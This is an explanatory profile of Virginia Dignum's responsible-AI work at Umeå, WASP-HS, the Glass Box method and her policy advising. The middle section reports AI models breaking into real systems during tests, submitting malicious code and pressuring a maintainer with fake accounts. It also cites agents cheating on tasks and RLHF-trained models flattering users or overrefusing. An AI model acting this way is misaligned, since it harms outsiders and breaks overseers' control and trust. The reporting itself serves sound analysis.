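# Virginia Dignum, responsible AI at Umeå University and the WASP-HS research programme

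## Who Virginia Dignum is, and what the Umeå group and WASP-HS are

Virginia Dignum is a Portuguese computer scientist who holds the chair of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in northern Sweden. She leads a research group there and directs the AI Policy Lab, which studies how laws and policies can deal with AI. She was also the first director of WASP-HS (the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program – Humanity and Society), but no longer runs it. WASP-HS is a national programme, started in 2019, through which two of the Wallenberg family's private foundations fund research on AI in the humanities and social sciences.

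Dignum uses "responsible AI" to mean that the people and organisations that build or use an AI system, not the machine itself, have a duty to answer for how it works and for the decision to use AI at all. She came to this position after a long career, first building AI systems and then modelling organisations in formal logic.

### From expert systems to societies of software agents

Dignum's first job, in 1986, was to develop an AI system that helped plan subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once suggested giving a family a house where other people already lived. In *Leading the way for ethical AI*, a profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Dignum says the incident taught her that an AI system is only as good as its data. She may have simplified the lesson in retelling it decades later, but it comes from her own experience of having to make such a system work.

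Dignum then worked in consultancy and system development for more than 12 years, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Virginia Dignum*. The work concerned knowledge management and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Dignum's research papers from the early 2000s list two affiliations, Utrecht University and Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Utrecht awarded Dignum a doctorate on 12 January 2004 for the thesis *A Model for Organizational Interaction*.

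The thesis belongs to the field of multi-agent systems, which studies several autonomous programs or people acting together. An agent here is a program that pursues goals and exchanges messages with other programs. Two years before the doctorate, Dignum, Meyer and colleagues had proposed a model for organising such agents in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (2002). In an open system, such as an electronic market, many different parties write the agents, and the market's designer cannot inspect or rewrite them. Dignum and colleagues also thought that a business needs some predictability and a commitment to common aims, so it could not let the behaviour of the whole emerge from the choices of individual agents, as researchers often did. They therefore treated every agent as a black box and specified the organisation around it.

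Their specification has three layers. The first is the organisational model, OM = (R, CF, I, N), where R is the set of roles, CF the shared vocabulary and message types, I the scripts for how roles interact, and N the norms. Each role has its own goals, norms and interaction rules. Roles can exclude one another, so an agent acting as a banker may not act as a seller at the same time. The second layer, the social model, assigns actual agents to the roles. An agent that joins makes a "social contract" with the society, which works much like a labour contract and fixes the agent's role, the rules, the period and the sanctions. In the third layer, the interaction model, agents make contracts with each other about particular dealings.

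A trading society serves as the example. A registrar keeps track of the buyers and sellers, and a market master introduces them to each other. Everybody registers, sellers list goods, buyers list requests, and then the two sides negotiate and settle. One norm for the last step reads:

OBL(buyer, pay-goods(Prod, Price, Seller), settle-trade)

An agent in the buyer role must pay the seller for the product when the trade is settled. The designer can give the agents less freedom by adding more "landmarks", which are conditions that an interaction must satisfy along the way.

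An agent can break an obligation in this logic. An obligation for agent *a* to bring about φ means that, in this society, it is preferable for *a* to be in a state where φ holds. If *a* does not reach such a state, this counts as a violation. A sanction is a further obligation that removes the violation once the agent fulfils it. The formulas specify what an agent brings about but not how, because an outside observer can only check the result.

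All of this was a conceptual framework, and Dignum and colleagues called the trading example very simplistic. *Knowledge Market*, which Virginia Dignum wrote with Frank Dignum, one of the thesis supervisors, describes a more realistic case. This was KennisNet, a project to get non-life experts at the insurer Achmea to share what they knew through quarterly workshops and a document server. After a year the project team surveyed the users, who greatly valued the workshops but hardly used the server. They wanted more personal contact, and they wanted to decide case by case whom to help and what they would get in return.

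The proposed remedy was a market of software agents that act for the experts, with roles taken from the organisational model. A gatekeeper admits members and a matchmaker finds partners. A notary registers agreements and sanctions those who break them, while a monitor watches deadlines and reports violations to the notary. Anyone looking for knowledge must first search the existing documents, offer something in return, and share the result as far as privacy allows.

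Much of Dignum's later approach to AI ethics already appears in these papers. People can set norms for a program that nobody can inspect, watch its behaviour and attach consequences to a breach. The Umeå group's Glass Box method applies the same idea by checking an opaque system's inputs and outputs against norms. In the 2002 model, however, the software agents take on responsibility for their roles, and the norms express what the society's "owners" want. In Dignum's later work, responsibility belongs to people and organisations, and the choice of values behind the norms becomes a research question.

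### Delft, and three terms

In 2006 the Dutch research council NWO gave Dignum a Veni grant, an early-career award, for the work on agent organisations. Dignum then became an associate professor in the faculty of technology, policy and management at Delft University of Technology. Dignum's research had shifted by the end of that period. TU Delft's *Dr. M. V. Dignum* describes research on value-sensitive design and on how to formalise ethical behaviour, and lists Dignum as executive director of the Delft Design for Values Institute.

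**Design for Values** is a family of methods for turning an abstract value into norms, and those norms into checkable requirements. A bank might start from fairness, adopt the norm that an applicant's sex must not affect a loan decision, and then require that approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women stay within a set margin of each other. Another bank could choose differently at each step, and writing the steps down lets others see and dispute those choices.

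A **socio-technical system** is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. KennisNet is a good example. Testing only the server would have missed the problem, because the server worked. The system still failed to spread knowledge until the experts, their workshops and their expectation that favours would be returned were taken into account.

Dignum organises responsible AI around the **ART principles** of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means being able to explain and justify decisions to the people they affect. Responsibility means that identifiable people answer for what the system does, including its mistakes. Transparency means that others can inspect how the system reaches its results and what data went into it. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank must justify the decision to the applicant, someone at the bank must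 answer for any error, and an auditor must be able to trace how the software reached the decision.

### The group at Umeå

Dignum moved to Sweden in October 2018. Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018) introduced her as one of the first professors recruited by WASP, the large Wallenberg programme for technical AI research. Her group, then called Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, had four members, and the university expected it to grow to about twelve. Dignum told the university that AI was by definition multidisciplinary and that she hoped to bring the humanities and social sciences into work that engineers had so far done mostly alone.

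The group is now the Responsible Artificial Intelligence group and belongs to the Department of Computing Science. That location matters for understanding it. Its members do write about ethics and policy, but they also build software and formal models. Umeå University's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* gives four research topics:

- AI governance, which covers the ethical, legal and economic issues that arise when autonomous agents act in teams, and the question of which values people want their systems to follow.
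- Systems engineering, or how to write modular, maintainable code for systems that respect those values.
- Social interaction, where the group develops formal theories of how social and organisational structure affects participants who differ from each other and act on their own.
- Teamwork between humans and software agents, including how people negotiate with such agents and whether they trust them.

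The third topic is close to the subject of the 2002 paper. The group still lists it as current work, which is better evidence of continuity than any resemblance between methods. The projects are more varied than the topics suggest, and have included bias-free chatbots, a mixed-reality aid for children with autism, and a study of AI, democracy and self-determination.

Dignum's personal web page, *Virginia Dignum*, from about early 2019, named a grant from WASP as the group's funding. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which also finances WASP, paid for the Glass Box project from 2019 to 2024, according to Umeå University's *AI Glass Box*. The European Union funded HumanE AI Net, a network of European research centres and companies in which Dignum led the work on ethics and responsible AI. A good deal of the group's support has thus come from a foundation that invests heavily in Swedish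 AI. This does not make the research unsound, but it is relevant because the group studies how to hold AI developers to account.

### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

WASP, WASP-HS, the research group and the AI Policy Lab are separate, but all have Wallenberg funding and some tie to Dignum, and Umeå University takes part in each. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation describes WASP-HS as "an independent and parallel program to WASP", so it is not part of the older programme despite the shared name.

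| Body | What it does | Who pays | Dignum's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, since 2015 | Technical research on AI, autonomous systems and software | Mainly the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation | Professor recruited through the programme |
| WASP-HS, since 2019 | Research on AI in the humanities and social sciences | Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation; Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation | First director, no longer in post |
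| Responsible AI group | Methods, software and theory for responsible AI | WASP; Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation; EU | Leader |
| AI Policy Lab, since 2024 | Policy research, advice and training | Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, in part | Director |

WASP is much larger than WASP-HS. It has five partner universities and around 80 industrial partners, and Umeå University expects it to run until at least 2031. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation had committed SEK 4.2 billion to WASP when the funders of WASP-HS were promising SEK 660 million. Umeå University hosts WASP-HS, but researchers all over Sweden receive its grants. In 2025, for example, WASP-HS decided to support five new research clusters for five years, and Uppsala University's *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI’s societal impact* (2025) reports that Uppsala researchers take part in all five and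 lead two. Older documents call WASP-HS "Humanities and Society", but its current name uses "Humanity" instead of "Humanities".

Dignum took up her chair in 2018, before WASP-HS started. The chair came from the technical programme, not from WASP-HS, which is often mistakenly credited with bringing her to Sweden.

The AI Policy Lab is the youngest of the four. Umeå University (2024) announced it on 18 January 2024, while the EU was completing its AI Act. The research group studies how to build and check systems, while the lab studies how rules and policies change society and how society should change them. The lab advises on complying with regulation, holds workshops for policymakers, and offers short fellowships to researchers from other faculties. One fellow, the sociologist Elin Kvist, wrote for the lab's online forum in 2025 about how generative AI affects the role of university teachers.

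### Dignum's posts in late 2026

Online biographies of Dignum go out of date quickly. The World Economic Forum's, on a page with a 2026 copyright notice, still lists her as scientific director of WASP-HS and an associate professor at Delft. In November 2026 her Umeå University staff page, *Virginia Dignum*, listed her current posts as professor of responsible AI, director of the AI Policy Lab, and senior adviser to the Wallenberg Foundations, but did not mention the directorship of WASP-HS.

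The staff page is also partly out of date. It still lists Dignum as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, but a biography from about 2025 by the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, describes her as a former member. That biography does confirm the professorship, the lab and the advisory post, so these three are probably still correct. It adds that Dignum became a Wallenberg Scholar, which is a personal research grant, in 2024, and that she chaired the technology policy council of the ACM, the international association of computer scientists, though it is less certain that she still chaired it in late 2026. Dignum has also kept a link with the Netherlands, as the title slide of *AI*, her lecture on responsibility, lists a guest professorship at the University of Amsterdam.

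## What responsible AI requires, and how the Umeå group tries to build it

### Why people have to answer for AI

Dignum's argument starts from the fact that people make AI systems for a purpose. They choose the task, the data and the model, and they decide when the result is good enough to use. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence – from Principles to Practice* (2022), a paper based on a keynote lecture, Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe. A recipe cannot make an apple pie by itself, and the pie depends just as much on the baker and the ingredients. In the World Federation of Exchanges' *AI does not happen to us*, she calls AI systems artefacts "whatever their level of autonomy".

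The effects of an AI system also depend on the people and institutions around it. People decide which decisions to automate and who has a say in them. Dignum's keynote paper gives the example of data. Organisations tend to take on problems they have data on, and stop seeing the others as problems. A more accurate program would not correct this, because the organisation chose the problem before anyone wrote the program.

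Dignum claims that only people and organisations can bear responsibility. Her 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, quoted at length in a review by Yorke-Smith (2020), holds that no intelligent artefact is autonomous in the original philosophical sense, so none can have the moral standing of a human being. The keynote paper raises the more practical concern that talk of responsible machines could let the people behind them escape accountability. She therefore defines responsible AI as a duty of people and organisations.

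The argument that software cannot be responsible because it is an artefact needs more support, since people also make companies for a purpose and Dignum holds companies responsible. A better reason is that a program owns nothing and a sanction against it does little for the people it harmed, whereas a company can pay damages and its managers can lose their jobs.

Software might still play some part in accountability. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a program would need in order to explain its actions to others, demand explanations from them and improve as a result. They borrow three phases of accountability from the study of public administration: one party reports, the two debate, and the other passes judgment and may impose a sanction. A program could plausibly handle the reporting and some of the debate. Dignum's 2002 model of agent societies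 also included sanctions for software agents. Giving software these roles is compatible with the later argument as long as the program's account does not replace the owner's.

### Question zero

People can answer for the decision to use AI only if they notice that they are making it. Dignum calls this "question zero", a phrase that appears in a heading of the keynote paper but is never explained there. On lecture slides from January 2024, Dignum worded it as "Should AI be used here?" By September 2025 Dignum was also asking "Should this AI system be built at all?" The first question applies to anyone considering an existing system, such as a hospital, while only a developer can decline to build one.

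The 2025 slides break question zero into four parts. Developers should weigh benefits to society against possible harms, and consider more than whether a system is feasible and profitable. They should do this early enough to put resources into something more valuable instead, and involve the people affected, including those who are usually ignored. Suppose a city wants a program to sort its backlog of benefit claims. By asking question zero, the city might discover that a shorter form would clear the backlog.

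Dignum has also raised the question in Swedish politics, in *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero* (Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum, 2024). The AI Policy Lab then built a self-assessment tool around the question, and Umeå University's *Responsible AI Self-assessment Workshop* (2025) invited public bodies, companies and academics to try it. In July 2026 Dignum and colleagues ran a workshop at HHAI, a conference on systems that combine people and AI. HHAI's *Question Zero* (2026) calls the question a "pre-deployment safety constraint" and extends it to the conditions for withdrawing a system later.

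A constraint has to be able to rule a system out, and it is not clear when this one would. The four parts are things to consider, with no threshold for any of them, and an organisation that fills in a self-assessment often wants the system already. Yorke-Smith complained in 2020 that the book lacked case studies. Six years later, the question of whether deploying a system is justified was better known, but the workshop's organisers still listed a formal framework for justifying deployment among the topics to explore, and they asked for case studies.

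### From rational to relational AI

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) applies the point about people and institutions to the definition of AI. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, sorts approaches to AI by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it does so rationally or as a human would. In every combination the system is a single reasoner. A rational agent takes its preferences as given and picks the best available way to satisfy them. Dignum objects that this model suits only situations where the agent has all the information it needs or can get it. Much human behaviour comes from habit, convention and power, and nobody can fully specify what a system should maximise in a social setting.

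Dignum therefore holds that AI models should cover change, or reaction, as well as thinking and acting. A lending program shows why this might matter. If it refuses everyone in a poor district, the district gets poorer, and the next year's data seem to confirm that the refusals were right. A program that treats its surroundings as fixed cannot represent how its own refusals made the district poorer.

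Dignum looks for a matching ethics in feminist theory and in Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people's identity comes from their connections with others. The account of Ubuntu she follows grounds human dignity in the capacity for communal relationships, whereas Kant grounds it in autonomy. She suggests borrowing a rule from medical ethics that allows someone to breach an ethical principle if doing so will probably enhance such relationships. She takes from feminist theory Alison Adam's 1995 proposal to worry less about what intelligence is and to ask whether we are prepared to accept AI systems in our lives, which is close to question zero. This ethics also gives a reason to involve the people affected, because outsiders cannot work out what is right alone if it depends on the relationships in a particular case.

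The rule about relationships could do serious harm, because a community may find harmony easier once it has silenced a dissenter. Dignum responds to the objection that Ubuntu clashes with individual autonomy by saying that every member of the community matters equally and deserves a hearing. But she gives designers no way to decide cases where harmony conflicts with a person's rights. Her position paper presents no system or experiment, and it works better as a criticism of the textbook picture than as a guide to building anything.

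### Are AI systems under their owners' control?

Both 2022 papers describe AI systems as tools that are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", but add that the systems' potential autonomy and ability to learn call for careful design. In 2026 several AI systems did things their owners had not intended.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings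 were real. Other developers had the same problem, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a further case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

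These cases refute the sentence as Dignum wrote it. Owners control whether a model runs and what it can access, but they do not fully control what it does once it is running. *Agentifying Agentic AI*, which Virginia Dignum wrote with Frank Dignum in 2025, concedes this when it warns that agents built on language models sometimes do very unexpected and harmful things.

Developers are still responsible here even if the model acted on its own, because people made the decisions that mattered beforehand. People usually aren't blamed for what they could not control, but a dog owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites a passer-by, even if the owner could not have held it back. In these tests, people chose to use models that could attack computer systems, and they set up the network. The British test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's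 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

Dignum's conclusion therefore holds without the claim about full control. The less developers can predict a model's behaviour, the more responsibility they bear for the decision to run it and for the barriers around it. Question zero then applies to tests as well as products. But the phrase "owners or users" leaves unclear how to divide responsibility when, as in the British case, one organisation built the model and another ran the test.

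### The Glass Box, step by step

If a model can behave in ways its owner doesn't expect, somebody has to check what it does. The Umeå group does this with a two-stage method called the Glass Box. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, including both Dignums, designed it for systems that outsiders cannot inspect, either for technical reasons or because the code is a trade secret (*Governance by Glass-Box*, 2019).

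The interpretation stage follows Design for Values, except that every requirement must concern the system's inputs or outputs. People write each norm in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a mortgage system, revealing only what the tax agency already knows might count as respecting the customer's privacy. The bank would then have to enter only this type of data.

In the observation stage, a monitor checks the system's inputs and outputs against the requirements. It doesn't need to examine the system's internal workings, so the same check works on a neural network and on a set of hand-written rules.

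Fairness takes more work than privacy, because a mortgage decision can be fair between bank and customer, between one customer and another, and over time. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest a norm under which a mortgage is affordable, and the bank should grant it, if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. A monitor can check this norm from a single application. The bank may still lend to a rich customer whose payments would exceed 30%.

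Equal treatment of similar customers is harder to check, because the monitor needs records of many applications and a definition of "similar". In the paper's example, customers are similar if they fall in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and their loans differ by no more than $5,000. Such a definition can introduce bias. For example, if the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

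The box can also be too strict or too loose. One possible norm caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, and another caps it at two percentage points above that rate. When the central bank's rate is 4%, both caps are 6%. When it is zero, the first norm requires mortgages to be interest-free, while the second allows 2%. Aler Tubella and colleagues think the second may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

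An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of norm. A company's program shortlists 40 out of 100 male job applicants and 28 out of 100 female applicants. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

| Step | Equal shortlisting rates | Equal treatment of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| Norm | Women and men should have similar chances of reaching the shortlist | The same standard should apply to everyone |
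| Requirement | The lower rate is at least 0.8 times the higher | One score threshold for all applicants |
| What the monitor needs | Each applicant's sex and result | Each applicant's score and result |
| Outcome | Fails: 0.70 is below 0.8 | Passes if everyone above the threshold, and nobody below it, is on the shortlist |

With 40 men on the shortlist, the company would need at least 32 women to meet the first requirement. If it reaches that number by lowering the threshold for women only, it violates the second. Both norms are reasonable readings of fairness, and the Glass Box offers no way to choose between them. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that all stakeholders should take part in the decision, with a record of who took part and what they decided. This lets people challenge the choice, but it does not stop the most powerful party from picking the norm that its system already meets.

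A monitor also misses anything that does not show in the inputs and outputs. If the program's score rewards unbroken years of employment, women who took time off to raise children score lower, and the company still passes the threshold test. The monitor records the scores but not how the program arrived at them, and it has no data on people who never applied. According to the paper's abstract, the system is guaranteed to adhere to the value, but according to the main text, checking the requirements only approximates compliance with it.

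Some risks call for an outside check. The rule "The model may connect only to the machines on this list" is easy to state and easy to check. With a mechanism to block other connections, it could have stopped the break-ins of 2026 without anyone having to understand the model first.

In 2019 Aler Tubella and colleagues outlined the Glass Box but left a formal language for the requirements and working implementations for particular systems to later work. Dignum's 2022 keynote paper described the group as still developing it. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) builds on the method but objects that its focus on measurable requirements limits it to technical compliance, while AI is a socio-technical system. This objection applies Dignum's own argument to the group's tool. For example, a bank's system could pass every check even if the bank should never have built it.

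### Explicit goals and norms for language models

The Glass Box treats the system as closed and puts the norms outside it. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) calls for explicit structure inside the system as well. It discusses AI agents that can take actions, such as booking a ticket, and are built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. It criticises such agents for acting without any explicit record of what they believe, want or have committed themselves to.

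Dignum and Dignum's running example is booking flights to a conference. An agent might book a morning flight that arrives just in time for the first session and a return flight after the last one. If asked again, it might book a return on the morning of the final day because that flight is on sale. The user could prevent this with a more careful instruction, but only if they thought of the problem beforehand. Other agents may meanwhile act on the bad booking, and somebody then has to undo all those steps. Dignum and Dignum would often prefer an agent that stops and asks.

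They propose to start from a traditional agent, in which programmers write down beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, and to let the language model fill in particular parts. The traditional agent checks that the result is the expected one. For the conference trip this would work roughly as follows:

- The agent has an explicit goal and limits on how to reach it. It searches direct and indirect flights within a geographical corridor and gives up when it has tried them all, so it never sends anyone from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.
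- Agents exchange messages of fixed types. "Tell me the guest's arrival time if you know it" is a different message from "find out the arrival time", so the other agent does not go and bother the guest.
- Agents share a plan. If the flight agent has to add a day, the hotel agent must extend the booking or change hotels, and the user has to hear about it or give permission.
- Norms tell an agent what others expect, but it can break them for good reason. Everyone accepts that a man will speed when his partner is about to give birth. A list of hard constraints cannot capture this.

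Dignum and Dignum compare ten such ideas from multi-agent research with current practice. They list six as missing or rarely used in language-model agents and the other four as present only in a weak form. They admit that older agents were limited because people had to add all the knowledge by hand, and that their own field failed to publicise its work. They report no experiment, so they do not show that a hybrid would book better flights.

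Agents have since done things that the paper gave little reason to expect. It called them fragile on tasks that need sustained reasoning, and said that their coordination was often shallow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Language models can plainly reason at length, and Dignum and Dignum now have to show that explicit beliefs and goals would add to this ability.

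Both results support another part of their proposal. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. Dignum and Dignum recommend this division of labour, in which the language model produces a result and something more predictable checks it. Most tasks have no such checker, and agents' record on those tasks is much worse. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

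The British test is the best case for explicit norms, since Claude Mythos 5 could often say that the attack was harmful and still carried it out. In a traditional agent, a norm against harming outsiders would directly affect which plan it chose. But somebody would have to write that norm so that the agent could recognise harm in situations nobody foresaw, and older agents lacked that kind of knowledge. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that some developers can make cheating rare, whether or not they use the structures Dignum and Dignum have in mind.

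### The critique of training from human feedback

Developers have mostly relied on training to make language models behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that would rank highly. A common aim is a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. A team from Umeå, Amsterdam and Delft, which included neither Dignum, assessed this method in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025). They accept that the method improves models but deny that it alone can make them safe or ethical.

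One of their complaints is that nobody defines the three words. They quote researchers at Anthropic who let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In Glass Box terms, the developer goes straight from a value to thousands of judgments without writing down the norm in between, so outsiders have no written norm to dispute. The raters may also guess what their mostly American or Western employers want, and their answers are then treated as human values in general.

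The three aims also conflict with each other. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to flatter, which makes it less honest. A model that avoids all harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

Some of the paper's claims about what models cannot do have aged badly, especially the claim that they cannot reason. The objection about who chooses the values does not depend on that claim, and it becomes more pressing as models become more capable. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want developers to design institutions and decision procedures together with the technology, so that laws and democratic bodies help decide which values a model should follow.

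## Advice to the EU, the OECD and the UN, and the view of AI risk behind it

Dignum has advised several of the bodies that try to write such rules. Expert groups usually publish one joint text, so her membership shows little more than that she had a chance to influence it. The evidence of her influence is best for the EU group, where an early draft credits some of its sources.

### The EU guidelines

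The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in 2018. Its 52 members, Dignum among them, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. In the guidelines, trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust. The group left the first mostly to legislators. For the other two it started from the fundamental rights in EU law, derived four principles from them (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and turned these into seven requirements. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn also sat on the HLEG, lists them:

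- People keep control of the system and can oversee it.
- The system is reliable and secure.
- It protects privacy, and its data are well managed.
- Others can find out how it works.
- It treats people fairly and does not discriminate.
- It is good for society and the environment.
- Somebody answers for its results.

The guidelines end with a list of questions for developers and users to check a system against the requirements. The Commission planned to trial the list in summer 2019 and review it in early 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The HLEG published the revised list in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The list is voluntary, and organisations that use it assess their own systems.

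The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act cites the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act's binding articles on high-risk systems cover many of the same subjects, including human oversight, data quality and robustness, and companies can be fined for breaking them.

Dignum's contribution is easiest to trace in the AI HLEG's principles. The group's December 2018 draft took five principles from AI4People, a project whose paper was written by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Dignum and 11 others. Four came from medical ethics, and the project added a fifth, explicability. The final guidelines dropped "do good" as a separate principle and kept versions of the other four.

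The draft also credits Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, with the method for translating values into design requirements. In the group's example, the right to dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, which in practice requires informed consent. This approach is called Design for Values, and Dignum had run the Delft institute of that name. She may well have argued for including it, but the suggestion could also have come from Aimee van Wynsberghe, another HLEG member from Delft, or from anyone in the group who had read Van de Poel.

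### The dispute over red lines

Two members of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held workshops and proposed several, including the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face, AI systems that hide that they are AI, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. The December draft lists these subjects as "critical concerns", with a note that the members could not agree on them. The final guidelines describe tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

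Metzinger (2019) complained about this in slides for the European Parliament three weeks before publication. After publication he called the process "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies and governments hold debates about ethics to postpone binding law. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in part, he called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He also called them the best in the world on the subject, which critics who quote him tend to leave out.

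The group's membership gave the charge some support. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby associations and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, also thought industry had too much influence. In *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the technology industry's lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, called the result "a breakthrough" and praised the variety of members. Access Now, the digital rights organisation of another member, supported the guidelines in *Laying down the law on AI* but described them as only a first step. Neither response really answers Metzinger, since a varied group can still let its largest bloc remove what it dislikes.

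Dignum does not appear to have replied in public either. She comes closest in an interview in *The AI agenda*, from Sweden's state research institute RISE, which addresses one of Metzinger's points. He had called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. In the interview, Dignum says that trust requires both reliable software and organisations that take responsibility for it. The two therefore largely agree about where responsibility lies, but the interview does not cover the red lines.

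The passage on long-term risk also met opposition from outside industry. The December draft mentioned artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision, and argued that even very unlikely harms deserve research if they are large enough. Only a footnote survived, which said that some members considered such risks possible and many others thought them unrealistic. According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. They do not say who told them this, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. If the account came from the other side of the dispute, it may overstate how firm the threat was. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, was also disappointed, but *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) does not mention a threat.

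The red lines were stronger in law than in the guidelines. The AI Act bans social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, and it requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It does not cover military AI. Metzinger was wrong if he expected talk about ethics to prevent regulation, though he may have been right that it caused delay. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists still complained, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

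### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Dignum's documented link with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, is through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Governments launched GPAI in June 2020 to connect research with policy, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. RISE lists Dignum as a member of GPAI's working group on responsible AI, and a 2023 European Commission biography still lists her as a GPAI member. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work into one partnership under the GPAI name.

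Neither biography mentions a post at the OECD itself. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, a year before GPAI existed, so Dignum's work for GPAI is not evidence that she helped write them.

### The United Nations

The UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to propose ways of governing AI internationally. Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023) reports that the body has 38 experts and that Dignum is the only Swede. She told the university that she wanted a "networked approach" that built on existing regional efforts. She also wanted a balanced debate, without fear-mongering or playing down the challenges.

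The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office at the UN. It did not propose a world agency with powers to inspect or license AI. The report fits what Dignum had asked for, but its proposals were also probably about as much as governments would accept, and the other 38 members could have arrived at the same list for different reasons.

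Governments endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution that set up the 40-member scientific panel and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over US objections. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither can bind a state or a company.

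Some of Dignum's colleagues would regard that weakness as an advantage. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) records a session that Dignum's AI Policy Lab helped to run at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson argued there that powerful interests would probably capture any single global structure. Another speaker, Anne Flanagan, preferred national rules that differ but work together.

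Dignum's role is clearest at UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. The Commission's biography describes her as the leader of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, and she is one of four named authors of the November 2021 version. It recommends that governments and companies protect children's data and safety, include children in the design of systems that affect them, and prepare them for a world with AI. The biography also lists her as a member of a UNESCO expert group on AI, but membership alone does not make her an author of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

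### "AI is not weather"

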